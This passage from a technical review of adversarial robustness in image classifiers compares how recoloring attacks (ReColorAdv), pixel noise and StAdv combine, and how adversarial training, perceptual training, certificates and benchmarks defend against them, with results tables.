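The combined attack takes more steps than noise alone to reach full strength. Going from 100 to 300 steps lowered the TRADES network's accuracy from 53.8% to 53.6% under noise alone and from 29.0% to 22.0% under the combined attack. Laidlaw and Feizi suggest that the combined attack needs more steps because it has more parameters to adjust.

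Even 300 attack steps are sometimes too few. Laidlaw and Feizi attacked a network trained against recoloring plus noise. StAdv alone reduced its accuracy to 2.7%, but recoloring, noise and StAdv together reduced it only to 4.6%. The combined attack can make every change that StAdv can make alone, so a perfect search would have left accuracy no higher than 2.7%. Some of the published accuracies under combined attacks are therefore too high.

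Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, compared two ways of searching for attacks that combine several changes to a picture. The attacks change hue, saturation, brightness, contrast and rotation, each through a single number, and can add L-infinity noise. One search takes ten steps on each change in turn, and the other adjusts them all together. With hue, saturation and noise, the first search fooled a noise-trained network on about 65% of the CIFAR-10 pictures that the network had classified correctly, compared with 43% for the joint search. Hsiung and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the number of variables. ReColorAdv plus noise might likewise be stronger if the search alternated between colors and noise.

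The order of the changes can matter too. On ImageNet, changing contrast and then adding noise fooled a noise-trained network on 58.2% of pictures, against 48.8% in the reverse order. For hue, the figures were 72.3% and 64.6%. But Jordan and colleagues found that order made little difference when they searched for the changes jointly. The ImageNet gap probably arises because the changes were searched for one at a time, so the last could be adjusted to suit those before it, and noise has far more values to adjust. Laidlaw and Feizi's formula puts the noise last.

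### How far accuracy falls

The CIFAR-10 results below all come from Laidlaw and Feizi's 300-step tests, with recoloring in CIELUV and noise of 8/255.

| Network | Noise | Recoloring | Recoloring and noise | Recoloring, noise and StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained against recoloring | 5.7% | 45.8% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Trained against L-infinity noise | 30.6% | 50.6% | 8.9% | 2.2% |
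| TRADES | 53.6% | 59.2% | 22.0% | 5.7% |

Noise alone fools the ordinary network on every picture, so adding recoloring cannot lower its accuracy further. The recoloring-trained network has little resistance to noise, so most of its drop in accuracy comes from the noise. The other two networks are more informative because they trained against noise and still lose more than half of their remaining accuracy when the attacker can also recolor the picture.

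The TRADES figures also show that the combined attack is stronger than the union of the two separate attacks. The network's clean accuracy was 84.4%. Noise alone lowered it by 30.8 points and recoloring alone by 25.2. Even if the two attacks had fooled the network on entirely different pictures, 28.4% of pictures would still have been classified correctly under both, so its union accuracy is at least that high. This assumes that the attacks don't correct pictures the network already gets wrong. Accuracy under the combined attack was 22.0%, so at least 6 in every 100 pictures survived noise and recoloring separately but not together. A stronger search for either attack alone might have caught some of these pictures, but the difference is too large to be due to rounding.

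Recoloring adds less once the attacker can also move pixels with StAdv. StAdv and noise together leave the TRADES network with 8.6% accuracy, and adding recoloring lowers that to 5.7%. So StAdv combines better with noise than ReColorAdv does, at least with these limits.

Hsiung and colleagues found the same pattern with their simpler changes. Their five changes without noise reduced a noise-trained network's accuracy from 87.0% to 21.3%, and adding noise of 8/255 reduced it to 3.7%. An ordinary network had 44.2% accuracy under the five changes and 0.0% when noise was added. Their limits are looser than ReColorAdv's, since hue may take any value and brightness may change by up to 0.2. One of the five changes is also a rotation of up to 10 degrees, not a recoloring. The results support the general point but do not measure ReColorAdv.

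### Strength and measured distance

A stronger attack is less impressive if it also changes the picture more. Laidlaw and Feizi therefore varied the limits on recoloring and noise and measured both the classifier's error rate and the images' average perceptual distance (LPIPS) from the originals. Combining recoloring with noise raised the error rate a lot and the distance only a little, and sometimes the distance fell. At any given error rate, some combination of the two gave the smallest distance.

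They present these results as charts. Jordan and colleagues give numbers for the similar case of noise and pixel movement, measured on a CIFAR-10 network that had trained against both:

| Noise limit (levels) | Movement limit (pixels) | Accuracy | LPIPS × 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | 36.1% | 2.83 |
| none | 1.6 | 24.3% | 5.00 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 28.2% | 2.67 |
| 8 | 0.4 | 22.8% | 2.63 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 9.7% | 4.13 |

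Adding a little movement to full noise makes the attack stronger and also lowers the distance, even though the attacker has more freedom to change the picture. This is probably because the loss stops falling once the network is wrong, so an attacker with two tools fools the network sooner and has less reason to keep changing the picture. The same reasoning would apply to combining recoloring with noise, since ReColorAdv uses the same kind of loss.

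When noise is added to a recoloring, the recoloring probably accounts for most of the LPIPS distance from the original image. *Localized Uncertainty Attacks (2021)* reports average LPIPS distances of 0.0069 for ReColorAdv and 0.0001 for noise on 100 CIFAR-10 images, with each attack under its usual limits. The noise distance would be larger against a hardened network.

LPIPS is limited evidence of how visible the combined attack is. In the study by Laidlaw and colleagues, average LPIPS distance closely matched how often people noticed an attack, but people saw only single attacks, never a recolored picture with added noise. The study also used photographs much larger than CIFAR-10's. The correlation may not hold for combined attacks, since noise that is hard to see on a textured surface might stand out on a flat, recolored one.

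Noise can also distort the measure itself, because LPIPS relies on a neural network that an attacker can fool like any other. *R-LPIPS (2023)* describes noise of at most 0.05 per channel that produces large LPIPS distances between nearly identical pictures. Laidlaw and Feizi aimed their noise at the classifier, not LPIPS, so their figures should be less affected, but the noise may still shift them in ways that have little to do with what people see.

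A small increase in distance also means only that the combined attack changes an image's appearance about as much as recoloring or noise alone. People often notice recoloring, so the change may already be fairly visible before the attacker adds any noise.

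## What does adversarial training against recoloring yield?

Adversarial training against ReColorAdv raises a network's accuracy under the attack from almost zero to between 46% and 69%, and lowers its accuracy on unaltered images only slightly. It gives little protection against other attacks. Under pixel noise, a network trained on recoloring is almost as inaccurate as an ordinary one. Training on pixel noise, however, gives fairly good protection against recoloring.

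### The recoloring-trained networks

Laidlaw and Feizi took a ResNet-32 that already classified CIFAR-10 well and trained it for another 50 epochs. Half of each batch was unaltered, and the other half was recolored in CIELUV by a 100-step attack on the current network. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with only ten attack steps per image, for 100 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 90 on ImageNet-100.

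A third result comes from *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025), which is about updating a defended network when new attacks appear. Dai and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10, a 28-layer network with unusually wide layers, on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, also with ten attack steps.

| Study | Pictures and network | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, trained on recoloring | Under recoloring, ordinary training | Under recoloring, trained on recoloring |
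|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw and Feizi | CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 92.2% | 88.7% | 3.0% | 45.8% |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 94.8% | 93.4% | 0.4% | 65.0% |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | ImageNet-100, ResNet-50 | 89.1% | 90.1% | 2.4% | 69.3% |
| Dai and colleagues | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | not given | 93.6% | not given | 67.5% |

Training against recoloring lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points for the small network and 1.4 points for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-100, it raised clean accuracy by 1 point, or about 50 of 5,000 pictures, so some of the gain may be chance. Training against L-infinity noise lowered clean accuracy by 7 to 8 points in the same three setups.

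Training against recoloring probably lowers clean accuracy only slightly because recoloring preserves most of the useful information in a picture. Edges stay in place and texture keeps most of its contrast, so the network can still use both. Noise of eight levels can erase or imitate faint texture, so a network trained to withstand it must rely less on that detail. The weak training attack may also limit the loss of accuracy, since ten steps won't always find the worst recoloring.

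### Why the first result is 20 points lower

The studies differ in the network, the training recipe, and the number of attack steps in training and in testing. The bound probably doesn't explain their different results, because the later studies kept the original 0.06.

Each study also ran ReColorAdv on a CIFAR-10 network trained against L-infinity noise of 8/255, and these networks scored 50.6%, 54.5% and 56.3%. The two later scores are 4 to 6 points above the one from 2019, while the recoloring-trained networks gained 19 to 22 points. If the later attacks had been much weaker than the 2019 attack, both kinds of network should have gained about the same amount. The later tests may have been a little easier, but most of the gap must come from the networks and how they were trained.

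The same gap appears in noise training, so it isn't specific to color. The 2019 network trained against noise kept 30.6% accuracy under that noise, and the 2021 network kept 49.0%. The 2019 network, a ResNet-32, has just under half a million adjustable weights, while the 2021 network, a ResNet-50, has 23.5 million. Dai and colleagues cite several papers which find that robust networks need more capacity than ordinary ones. The 2019 network was also worse on clean pictures, even though half of its training pictures were clean, which also suggests that it was too small. Nobody has varied the size and the training recipe separately, so how much each contributes is unknown.

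In 2019, this weakness made the network trained on recoloring less accurate even under recoloring (45.8%) than the one trained on noise (50.6%). With the larger networks, training on recoloring gave the higher accuracy, by about 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 32 points on ImageNet-100.

### How narrow the gain is

The next table compares how well each kind of training defends against the attack it did not include. The noise budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet-100.

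| Study | Trained on recoloring, tested on noise | Trained on recoloring, tested on StAdv | Trained on noise, tested on recoloring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laidlaw and Feizi, CIFAR-10 | 5.7% | 3.6% | 50.6% |
| Laidlaw and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 0.0% | 54.5% |
| Laidlaw and colleagues, ImageNet-100 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 37.5% |
| Dai and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 7.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% |

An ordinary network scores 0.0% under the same noise, so training on recoloring raises this score by a few points on CIFAR-10 and essentially not at all on ImageNet-100. An attacker who knows that a network was trained only on recoloring would use noise instead.

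Recoloring-trained networks may resist weaker noise better. Dai and colleagues found that their network kept 37.2% accuracy under an L2 attack with a budget of 0.5, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues' network kept 3.9% at a budget of 1. The two networks and their training also differ, but the budget is the more likely cause of the gap. Recoloring training therefore seems to slightly increase how far an image must be changed, in any direction, before the network misclassifies it, but not enough to matter at the usual budgets.

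### Why noise training transfers and recoloring training doesn't

Laidlaw and Feizi suggest that training against noise or recoloring gives some robustness to the other because both change pixel values in place, while StAdv moves pixels around. This fits the results for StAdv, as networks trained on it scored only 3% to 8% under recoloring in all the studies. But the explanation applies equally in both directions, so it can't account for why noise training helps against recoloring much more than recoloring training helps against noise.

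A better explanation is that the two sets of changes differ in size. Any recoloring that shifts no channel by more than eight levels is also a permitted noise pattern, so noise training already covers mild recolorings. Recoloring training covers only the noise patterns that change identical colors in the same way, a tiny share of all noise patterns on a large image.

The approximation that explained why the two attacks add up gives a more exact version, with $g_p$ again for the loss's sensitivity to pixel $p$, $\epsilon_1$ for the noise budget and $\epsilon$ for the recoloring cap. A sum of numbers is never larger in size than the sum of their sizes, so

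$$\underbrace{\epsilon \sum_k \Big|\sum_{p \text{ of shade } k} g_p\Big|}_{\text{gain from recoloring}} \;\le\; \epsilon \sum_p |g_p| \;=\; \frac{\epsilon}{\epsilon_1}\,\underbrace{\epsilon_1 \sum_p |g_p|}_{\text{gain from noise}}.$$

If noise training limits how much noise can raise the loss, it also limits how much recoloring can raise it, to at most $\epsilon/\epsilon_1$ times the limit for noise. This ratio is about 3 for an RGB recoloring cap of $\epsilon = 0.1$ and a noise cap of $\epsilon_1 = 8/255$. Training on recoloring does not limit the damage from noise in the same way. For example, if two pixels of the same shade have loss gradients $g = 3$ and $g = -3$, their effects cancel under any recoloring, so the training does not reduce either gradient. Noise can shift the two pixels in opposite directions and raise the loss by $0.031 \times 6$, or about 0.19.

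Two predictions follow from this account, and both roughly fit the data. First, noise training should help less against recoloring when the noise budget is small compared with the recoloring cap. On ImageNet-100, Laidlaw and colleagues set the noise budget at half its CIFAR-10 size, and the noise-trained network reached only 37.5% accuracy under recoloring. Second, recoloring training should help less against noise on larger images, where more pixels share each color. The recoloring-trained network did worse against noise on ImageNet-100 than on CIFAR-10, even though the noise was half as large. Neither comparison is a clean test, because the images and the training also differed.

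Dai and colleagues trained one network on each of twelve attacks and tested each network on all twelve. Of the eleven networks that had not trained on recoloring, only three were more than 12% accurate against it. They had trained on L-infinity noise (56.3%), L2 noise (33.7%) and an attack that alters a picture's JPEG-compressed form (34.7%). These three attacks make small changes across the whole picture, while most of the others warp it or lay a visible pattern over it, such as snow or wood grain.

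They also prove a general inequality about transfer. Write $\mathcal{L}_1$ and $\mathcal{L}_2$ for a network's average loss under two attacks, and $m_1(x)$ and $m_2(x)$ for the farthest that each attack can move the network's class scores on picture $x$. If attack 1 does more damage, then with high probability

$$\mathcal{L}_1 - \mathcal{L}_2 \;\le\; \frac{M}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(m_1(x_i) + m_2(x_i)\big) + D,$$

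where $M$ limits how fast the loss can change with the scores and $D$ allows for having only $n$ sample pictures. A network whose scores hardly move under either attack must do about equally well against both. The inequality treats the attacks alike, so it doesn't predict which kind of training transfers better. It does suggest a remedy, which is to add a term to the training loss that grows with the distance the scores move.

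This remedy is based on the only explanation of transfer that has been tested directly. When Dai and colleagues added the term to noise training, accuracy under recoloring rose from 56.3% to 61.0%, and accuracy under noise stayed at about 51%. A version that needs less computation, which penalizes score changes under random noise, raised accuracy under recoloring to 70.5%. The network trained on recoloring itself reached 67.5%, but its clean accuracy was 93.6%, compared with 80.7% for the network trained with this penalty.

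These gains may partly reflect a weakness in the test. A network can reduce the extra term by giving all classes similar scores, which can leave all its answers unchanged. ReColorAdv's fixed smoothness penalty then has more relative weight in the attack's objective, so the search finds a milder recoloring. StAdv has a similar penalty, so if the study kept both, networks with the extra term should appear to gain most against these two attacks.

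For the network trained on L2 noise, the term added about 17 points of accuracy under both recoloring and StAdv, and no more than 8 under any of the other ten attacks. For the recoloring-trained network, a similar term raised accuracy under recoloring from 67.5% to 84.0% and under StAdv from 0.0% to 30.9%, while accuracy under L-infinity noise fell from 7.0% to 5.8%. Real robustness could produce this pattern too. A simple check would be to multiply the network's scores by ten before the attack, which weakens the penalty.

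### Training beyond the test bound

Laidlaw and colleagues were surprised that a network not trained on recoloring could withstand it better than one that was. Perceptual adversarial training (PAT), which trains against any change within a set LPIPS distance, reached 71.0% accuracy under recoloring on CIFAR-10, 6 points above the network trained on recoloring. They conjectured that training on a wider range of changes makes robustness carry over better to new images. To test this, they trained another network on recolorings with twice the usual bound and tested it at the usual bound.

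| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Under recoloring at the usual bound | Under L-infinity noise | Under StAdv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at the usual bound | 93.4% | 65.0% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| Trained at twice the bound | 92.0% | 81.2% | 12.5% | 0.3% |

Clean accuracy fell 1.4 points alongside the 16-point gain. Training at twice the bound also worked for StAdv, raising accuracy under the attack from 53.9% to 76.1% and lowering clean accuracy from 86.2% to 83.9%. The gain against recoloring barely improved the network's resistance to other attacks.

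The experiment shows that a wider training bound helps, but not why. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the gain to better generalization. If they are right, a network trained at the usual bound should do much better under attack on its training pictures than on new ones, but they don't report that comparison. Another possible reason is that the training attack took only ten steps while the test attack took 200, so the test attack could find recolorings that the training attack had missed. Doubling the bound gives a short search more room, and its best result may then be about as harmful as the worst recoloring inside the original bound. If so, training at the usual bound with more steps should recover much of the gain, though it would take much more computation.

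Robustness seems to fall off quickly beyond the training bound. In the visibility study on ImageNet-100, doubling ReColorAdv's bound from 0.06 to 0.12 raised its success rate against recoloring-trained networks from 30.8% to 71.1%. A 30.8% success rate implies 69.2% accuracy, almost exactly the 69.3% reported for the network in the first table, so this is probably the same network, trained at 0.06. Its accuracy at twice that bound would then be only about 29%. A defender who isn't sure how far an attacker will go has good reason to train well past the expected limit, and recoloring makes this unusually practical. Recolorings that large are easy to see, but they don't change what the object is, so the training label stays correct.

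### How far to trust the figures

All of these robust accuracies are upper limits, and some were tested more thoroughly than others. Laidlaw and Feizi used 300 attack steps, Laidlaw and colleagues used 200, and Dai and colleagues used 20.

In the 2019 results, increasing the attack from 100 to 300 steps lowered the recoloring-trained network's accuracy from 50.2% to 45.8% under CIELUV recoloring and from 50.1% to 43.5% under RGB recoloring. Accuracy was still falling at 300 steps, and no published run uses more, so where it levels off is unknown.

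Step counts are not directly comparable across studies, because a search with larger steps needs fewer of them to cross the allowed range. In training, Dai and colleagues moved by an eighth of the bound per step, so eight steps in one direction were enough to reach it. At the 2019 learning rate of 0.001, the same distance took about 60 steps. If Dai and colleagues' 20-step test also used the large steps, it could reach the edge of the allowed set but had few steps left to refine the result. Their 67.5% is probably the most generous of the figures, although it is close to the 65.0% from 2021.

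The same study reports two CIFAR-10 networks trained the same way, against L2 noise of 0.5. Their clean accuracies agree to within 0.1 points, and their accuracies under L2 noise, L-infinity noise and StAdv agree to within 1.3 points. But under recoloring, one scores 44.9% and the other 33.7%. With 10,000 test pictures, the random choice of pictures would explain a difference of only about half a point. Either two near-identical training runs can differ considerably in resistance to recoloring, or the test gives unstable results. A difference of 5 or 10 points between two networks that did not train on recoloring therefore means little unless someone repeats the training several times. Nobody has published such repeats for recoloring-trained networks either.

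For pixel noise, the two later studies use all or part of AutoAttack, so the network has to classify a picture correctly under several attacks. Recoloring has no equivalent, and each recoloring accuracy comes from one gradient search in one color space with the smoothness penalty on. The 2019 network trained on CIELUV recoloring was slightly less accurate under RGB recoloring than under CIELUV recoloring, so its accuracy would probably have been below 43.5% if a picture had counted as correct only when the network got it right under both attacks. Removing the penalty, restarting the search from several random points and adding an attack that doesn't rely on gradients would each make the test stricter.

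### Simple recolorings are easier

Training works much better when the attacker has only a few numbers to choose. In an extreme case, the attacker puts a tinted transparent film in front of the camera. *Adversarial Color Film* (2022) reports that a ResNet-50 trained on a ready-made set of film-tinted ImageNet pictures classified more than 95% of the attacked pictures correctly.

That figure is too optimistic. A standard ResNet-50 gets roughly 80% of ImageNet test pictures right, so the attacked pictures must have been easier than the usual test set or have overlapped with the training pictures. The training also used fixed pictures rather than new attacks generated as the network changed, and an attacker could look for new tints that fool the trained network. Still, a film has so few settings that a training set can cover them fairly densely, which would be impossible for the 46,875 numbers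 stored in ReColorAdv's RGB lattice.

### Certificates

A certificate is a proof that no change within a specified set alters the network's answer, so it doesn't depend on how well anyone searched for an attack. For color changes, researchers have mostly obtained certificates by randomized smoothing. The defender makes many copies of the picture, changes each by a random amount, and returns the network's most frequent answer.

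Brightness is the easiest case. Suppose the defender adds a random shift to every pixel value of a copy, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the network gives the winning answer on a share $p$ of such copies. An attacker who has already brightened the picture by $b$ merely slides the whole bell curve along by $b$. The winning answer can't change as long as

$$|b| < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

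where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations above the middle that leaves a share $p$ of the curve below it. With $\sigma = 0.3$, for example, a guarantee against shifts of up to 0.4 requires the network to agree with itself on about 91% of the copies.

*General Lipschitz* (2023) certifies about 68% of 500 test images against brightness shifts of up to ±0.4, a similar share against contrast changes between 0.6 and 1.4 times the original, and about 62% against both together. The brightness limit is four times ReColorAdv's RGB cap, so the guarantee is strong, but it covers only a narrow family of changes. *GSmooth* (2022) extends the approach to more complicated changes such as blurring and pixelation, with lower certified accuracy than for changes like brightness.

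Other certificates cover slightly richer color changes. *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (2021) deals with gamma correction, $f(c) = c^\gamma$, a one-number curve common in photo editing. It also allows for the rounding that happens when a program saves the result with a limited number of levels per channel. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) handles separate scaling of the three channels,

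$$(R, G, B) \to \frac{(2^{\theta_R} R,\; 2^{\theta_G} G,\; 2^{\theta_B} B)}{\text{the largest resulting value}},$$

as well as changes of hue, brightness and saturation. Its guarantee concerns accuracy over a whole collection of pictures, so it doesn't say which individual answers are safe.

No published certificate appears to cover the smooth, free-form functions that ReColorAdv uses. The method relies on the attacker's change and the defender's random change combining into a single change of the same kind, with the numbers simply adding up or multiplying. Two brightness shifts do this, and so do two gamma corrections. Suppose instead that an attacker applies a color function with shift $s$ and the defender then applies a random one with shift $r$. A color $c$ ends up at

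$$c + s(c) + r\big(c + s(c)\big).$$

The defender's shift now depends on where the attacker has moved the color, so the two shifts don't just add together, and the simple proof no longer works.

A certificate against all pixel changes within an L-infinity budget of 0.1 would also cover RGB recoloring, which stays within that budget. On CIFAR-10, such changes can move an image an L2 distance of up to $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072}$, or about 5.5. Smoothing with random pixel noise certifies an L2 distance of $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $p$ is the fraction of noisy copies that the network gives the same label. Even with $p$ at 99.9%, certifying a distance of 5.5 would require a $\sigma$ of about 1.8, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. That much noise would obscure most of a 32 by 32 photograph.

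## Can one model resist recoloring, pixel noise and other attacks together?

One network can partly resist recoloring, pixel noise and pixel movement if the attacker must pick one of them for each picture. In a 2025 study, the best CIFAR-10 networks kept about 41% accuracy when the attacker could choose the most damaging of four attacks, and recoloring was usually the easiest to withstand. Resisting recoloring and noise in the same picture is much harder, and the first attempt to train for it failed.

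### Training on the combined attack

Laidlaw and Feizi trained a ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10 images altered by both a CIELUV recoloring and noise of up to 8/255. Its accuracy under the same combined attack was only 5.2%, compared with 8.9% for a ResNet-32 trained on noise alone and 22.0% for the TRADES network. Neither of those two networks was trained on recolored images.

The network with combined training also did badly against each half of the attack. The table compares it with the noise-trained network at 100 and 300 attack steps.

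| Test attack | Trained on recoloring and noise, 100 steps | Same network, 300 steps | Trained on noise, 100 steps | Same network, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 21.4% | 7.5% | 32.2% | 30.6% |
| Recoloring | 25.4% | 19.5% | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Recoloring and noise | 14.9% | 5.2% | 12.7% | 8.9% |

The combined training seems to have helped with 100 steps, the number used in training, since 14.9% is higher than 12.7%, but the order reverses with 300 steps.

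Laidlaw and Feizi note that it is difficult to train efficiently against the combined attack because the attack needs more steps. On a CIFAR-10 image, it adjusts 52,224 numbers, and 100 steps may not be enough to find a strong adversarial example. The network would then train on examples that are too easy.

That explanation is incomplete. The first row of the table covers noise alone, and the noise attack adjusts the same 3,072 numbers for both networks. Yet the extra 200 steps lowered the noise-trained network's accuracy by 1.6 points and the other network's by 13.9, so the difference must come from the networks.

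This is probably because the combined training made short searches fail. Images that fool the network still exist close to the originals, but its gradients no longer lead an attacker to them within 100 steps. Researchers call this gradient masking. The step counts suggest this explanation but don't prove it, and an attack that uses no gradients would be a good test.

The network trained on both attacks scored 88.5% on unaltered pictures, almost the same as the one trained on recoloring alone (88.7%) and well above the one trained on noise (84.8%). These scores fit this reading, since real resistance to noise usually lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures by more than 0.2 points.

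Training on recoloring along with the other attacks seems to make accuracy under noise fall sharply as the noise attack takes more steps. A network trained on noise and StAdv, without recoloring, scored 36.5% under noise with 100 steps and 35.4% with 300, slightly better than the network trained on noise alone. When recoloring was added to that mixture, accuracy under noise fell from 18.0% to 7.3% as the steps increased. The results don't show why recoloring has this effect.

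### Training on one attack at a time

Most later work alters each training picture with one attack at a time. Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to do this. Both attack every training picture in all $k$ ways separately, which gives $k$ losses $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_k$, and then train on

$$\ell_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ell_j \qquad\text{or}\qquad \ell_{\max} = \max_j \ell_j.$$

Suppose a picture of a cat has a loss of 0.2 after recoloring, 0.4 after L2 noise, 1.5 after L-infinity noise and 2.1 after StAdv. Average training uses the mean loss of 1.05, so all four altered pictures affect the update. Maximum training uses the highest loss, 2.1, so only the StAdv picture affects the update. Maximum training is closer to what union accuracy measures.

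Both methods run $k$ attacks on each picture, so they take about $k$ times as long as ordinary adversarial training. Random training is faster because it picks a single attack for each batch.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the three methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-50, using four attacks: L-infinity noise of 8/255, L2 noise with a budget of 1, StAdv and ReColorAdv. The table also includes their own method, PAT, which was not trained on any of these attacks.

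| Training | Clean accuracy | L-infinity noise | StAdv | Recoloring | Union of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity noise only | 86.8% | 49.0% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% |
| Random | 85.2% | 22.0% | 1.2% | 46.9% | 0.7% |
| Average | 86.8% | 39.9% | 20.3% | 64.8% | 14.7% |
| Maximum | 84.0% | 25.7% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% |
| PAT, distance from the network itself | 82.4% | 30.2% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% |
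| PAT, distance from AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% |

An ordinary network has 94.8% clean accuracy and a union accuracy of zero. Average and maximum training lower clean accuracy by 8 to 11 points, not much more than training on noise alone does.

Average and maximum training both reach about 64% accuracy under recoloring, close to the 65.0% that training on recoloring alone achieved in that study. The network can therefore learn to resist the other attacks while keeping its resistance to recoloring. The trade-off is mainly between noise and StAdv. Compared with average training, maximum training doubles accuracy under StAdv but lowers it by 14 points under L-infinity noise.

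Random training did worst, but that seems to depend on the experimental setup. Dai and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2025 with a WideResNet-28-10 and got a union accuracy of 30.8% from random training, 30.4% from average training and 37.4% from maximum training. They used a smaller L2 budget of 0.5, tested StAdv and recoloring with 20 steps instead of 200, and kept each network's best epoch. The smaller budget and shorter tests would raise all three scores, but these changes don't easily explain why random training, which had been far behind average training, was now level with it.

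### Perceptual adversarial training

All of these methods require a list of attacks in advance. Perceptual adversarial training replaces the list with a limit on LPIPS distance:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x',x)\le\epsilon} L(\theta, x', y)\Big], \qquad d(x',x) = \|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|_2.$$

This is Mądry and colleagues' formula with a different allowed set, and $\phi(x)$ is the list of activations LPIPS uses to measure distance.

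The LPIPS limit is harder to enforce than a pixel limit, because nobody can simply clip a picture back inside it. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore turn the limit into a penalty and maximize

$$L(\theta, x', y) - \lambda \max\big(0,\; d(x',x) - \epsilon\big).$$

The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows steadily outside it. For testing, the attack adjusts $\lambda$ until the picture is within the limit. For training, a faster version follows a preset schedule for $\lambda$ and skips the final correction, so some pictures land slightly outside the limit, which does no harm in training but would invalidate a test.

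A trainer can measure the distance with a separate, fixed network such as AlexNet or with the network being trained, in which case the distance changes as the network learns.

PAT can cover such different attacks because they change images by similar LPIPS distances. Laidlaw and colleagues measured how far five kinds of attack moved ImageNet-100 pictures. The L2 and L-infinity distances differed greatly between attacks, so a pixel limit wide enough for all five would also allow changes far too large to train on. The LPIPS distances were close enough that one moderate limit included all five.

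On CIFAR-10, PAT with the network's own distance has nearly the same union accuracy as maximum training (21.9% against 21.4%) and slightly lower clean accuracy, but it takes about a quarter of the training time and needs no list of attacks. PAT with AlexNet reaches 27.8% union accuracy, but its clean accuracy is 23 points lower than an ordinary network's, which is a large loss for most uses.

The gap between the methods is larger on ImageNet-100, where average and maximum training required too much computation to run. There the union also includes the JPEG attack. Union accuracy was 32.5% for PAT, 12.3% for training on L2 noise, and 0.9% for random training. PAT's clean accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 89.1% for an ordinary network. Under recoloring, PAT's accuracy was 45.1%, well below the 69.3% of the network trained on recoloring alone. On CIFAR-10, which has smaller images, PAT was the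 more accurate of the two under recoloring.

PAT's resistance to recoloring, noise and pixel movement doesn't extend to other changes of similar LPIPS size. When Laidlaw and colleagues attacked the PAT networks with the full LPIPS-bounded attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 2.1% for the first version and 9.8% for the AlexNet version. On ImageNet-100, no network's accuracy exceeded 2.4%.

### Recoloring among nine attacks

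Union accuracy depends heavily on which attacks are in the set and how strong they are. Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023), in *MultiRobustBench*, tried to reduce that dependence by testing 16 trained CIFAR-10 networks against nine types of attack at 20 strengths each. The MultiRobustBench site lists the nine types as L1, L2 and L-infinity noise, two JPEG attacks, an elastic attack that warps the picture, StAdv, ReColorAdv and LPIPS-bounded attacks. The ReColorAdv bound ranges from 0.005 to 0.1, so the original bound of 0.06 is a little above the middle.

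The benchmark compares each network with a specialist. For every attack and strength, a ResNet-18 trained on exactly that attack sets the standard, and the score is

$$100 \times \frac{\text{accuracy of the tested network}}{\text{accuracy of the specialist}}.$$

If the specialist gets 60% under some recoloring and the tested network gets 45%, the tested network's score is 75. Measuring against the specialist keeps one very hard attack from dominating the overall result, since the specialist will also do badly on it.

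The two attacks that move pixels, the elastic attack and StAdv, were harder for the 16 networks to withstand than recoloring or any other attack tested. The best scores, averaged over attack strengths, were 38.48 on the elastic attack and 50.35 on StAdv. None of the networks had trained on recoloring, so their recoloring results measure only how well other training carries over to it.

Averaged over all attacks, the best network scored 67.76 after training on L1, L2 and L-infinity noise with extra data. On the single worst combination of attack and strength, the best score was 3.30, from a network trained with an extended form of PAT, followed by plain PAT at 3.04. Every network did worse than random guessing on at least one attack. This test is harsher than the one behind the union figures above because some of its 180 attacks are much stronger.

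In one side experiment, adding a million synthetic training pictures helped PAT networks against noise, JPEG and LPIPS attacks but clearly hurt them against recoloring and StAdv at those attacks' worst strength. In another, larger networks did better than smaller ones against recoloring and StAdv but worse against the other attacks. More data and larger networks have driven most of the recent progress against L-infinity noise, but only larger networks helped against recoloring in these experiments.

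The benchmark leaves plain changes of hue, saturation, brightness and contrast out of its ranking because they are much weaker than ReColorAdv.

### Adding recoloring to a network already in use

A defender may learn about an attack only after deploying a network. In the 2025 study by Dai and colleagues, maximum training on four attacks took about 61 hours, too long to repeat for every new attack. They propose continual robust training, in which the defender trains the network fully on one attack, then updates it briefly whenever another becomes known. The defender accepts weak resistance to the new attack for a short period and expects good resistance to all known attacks afterward.

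Their main CIFAR-10 sequence starts with 100 epochs on L2 noise and then adds StAdv, L-infinity noise and finally ReColorAdv, with 10 epochs for each. They compare three kinds of update:

- Train only on the newest attack.
- Run all known attacks on each picture and train on the worst.
- Pick one known attack per batch, choosing more often the attacks that the network currently fails on.

The following table gives the results after the recoloring update. The regularizer in two of the rows is an extra training term.

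| Update | Clean accuracy | L-infinity noise | StAdv | Recoloring | Union of four | Hours for the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest attack only | 90.4% | 29.6% | 3.9% | 69.0% | 2.5% | 3.1 |
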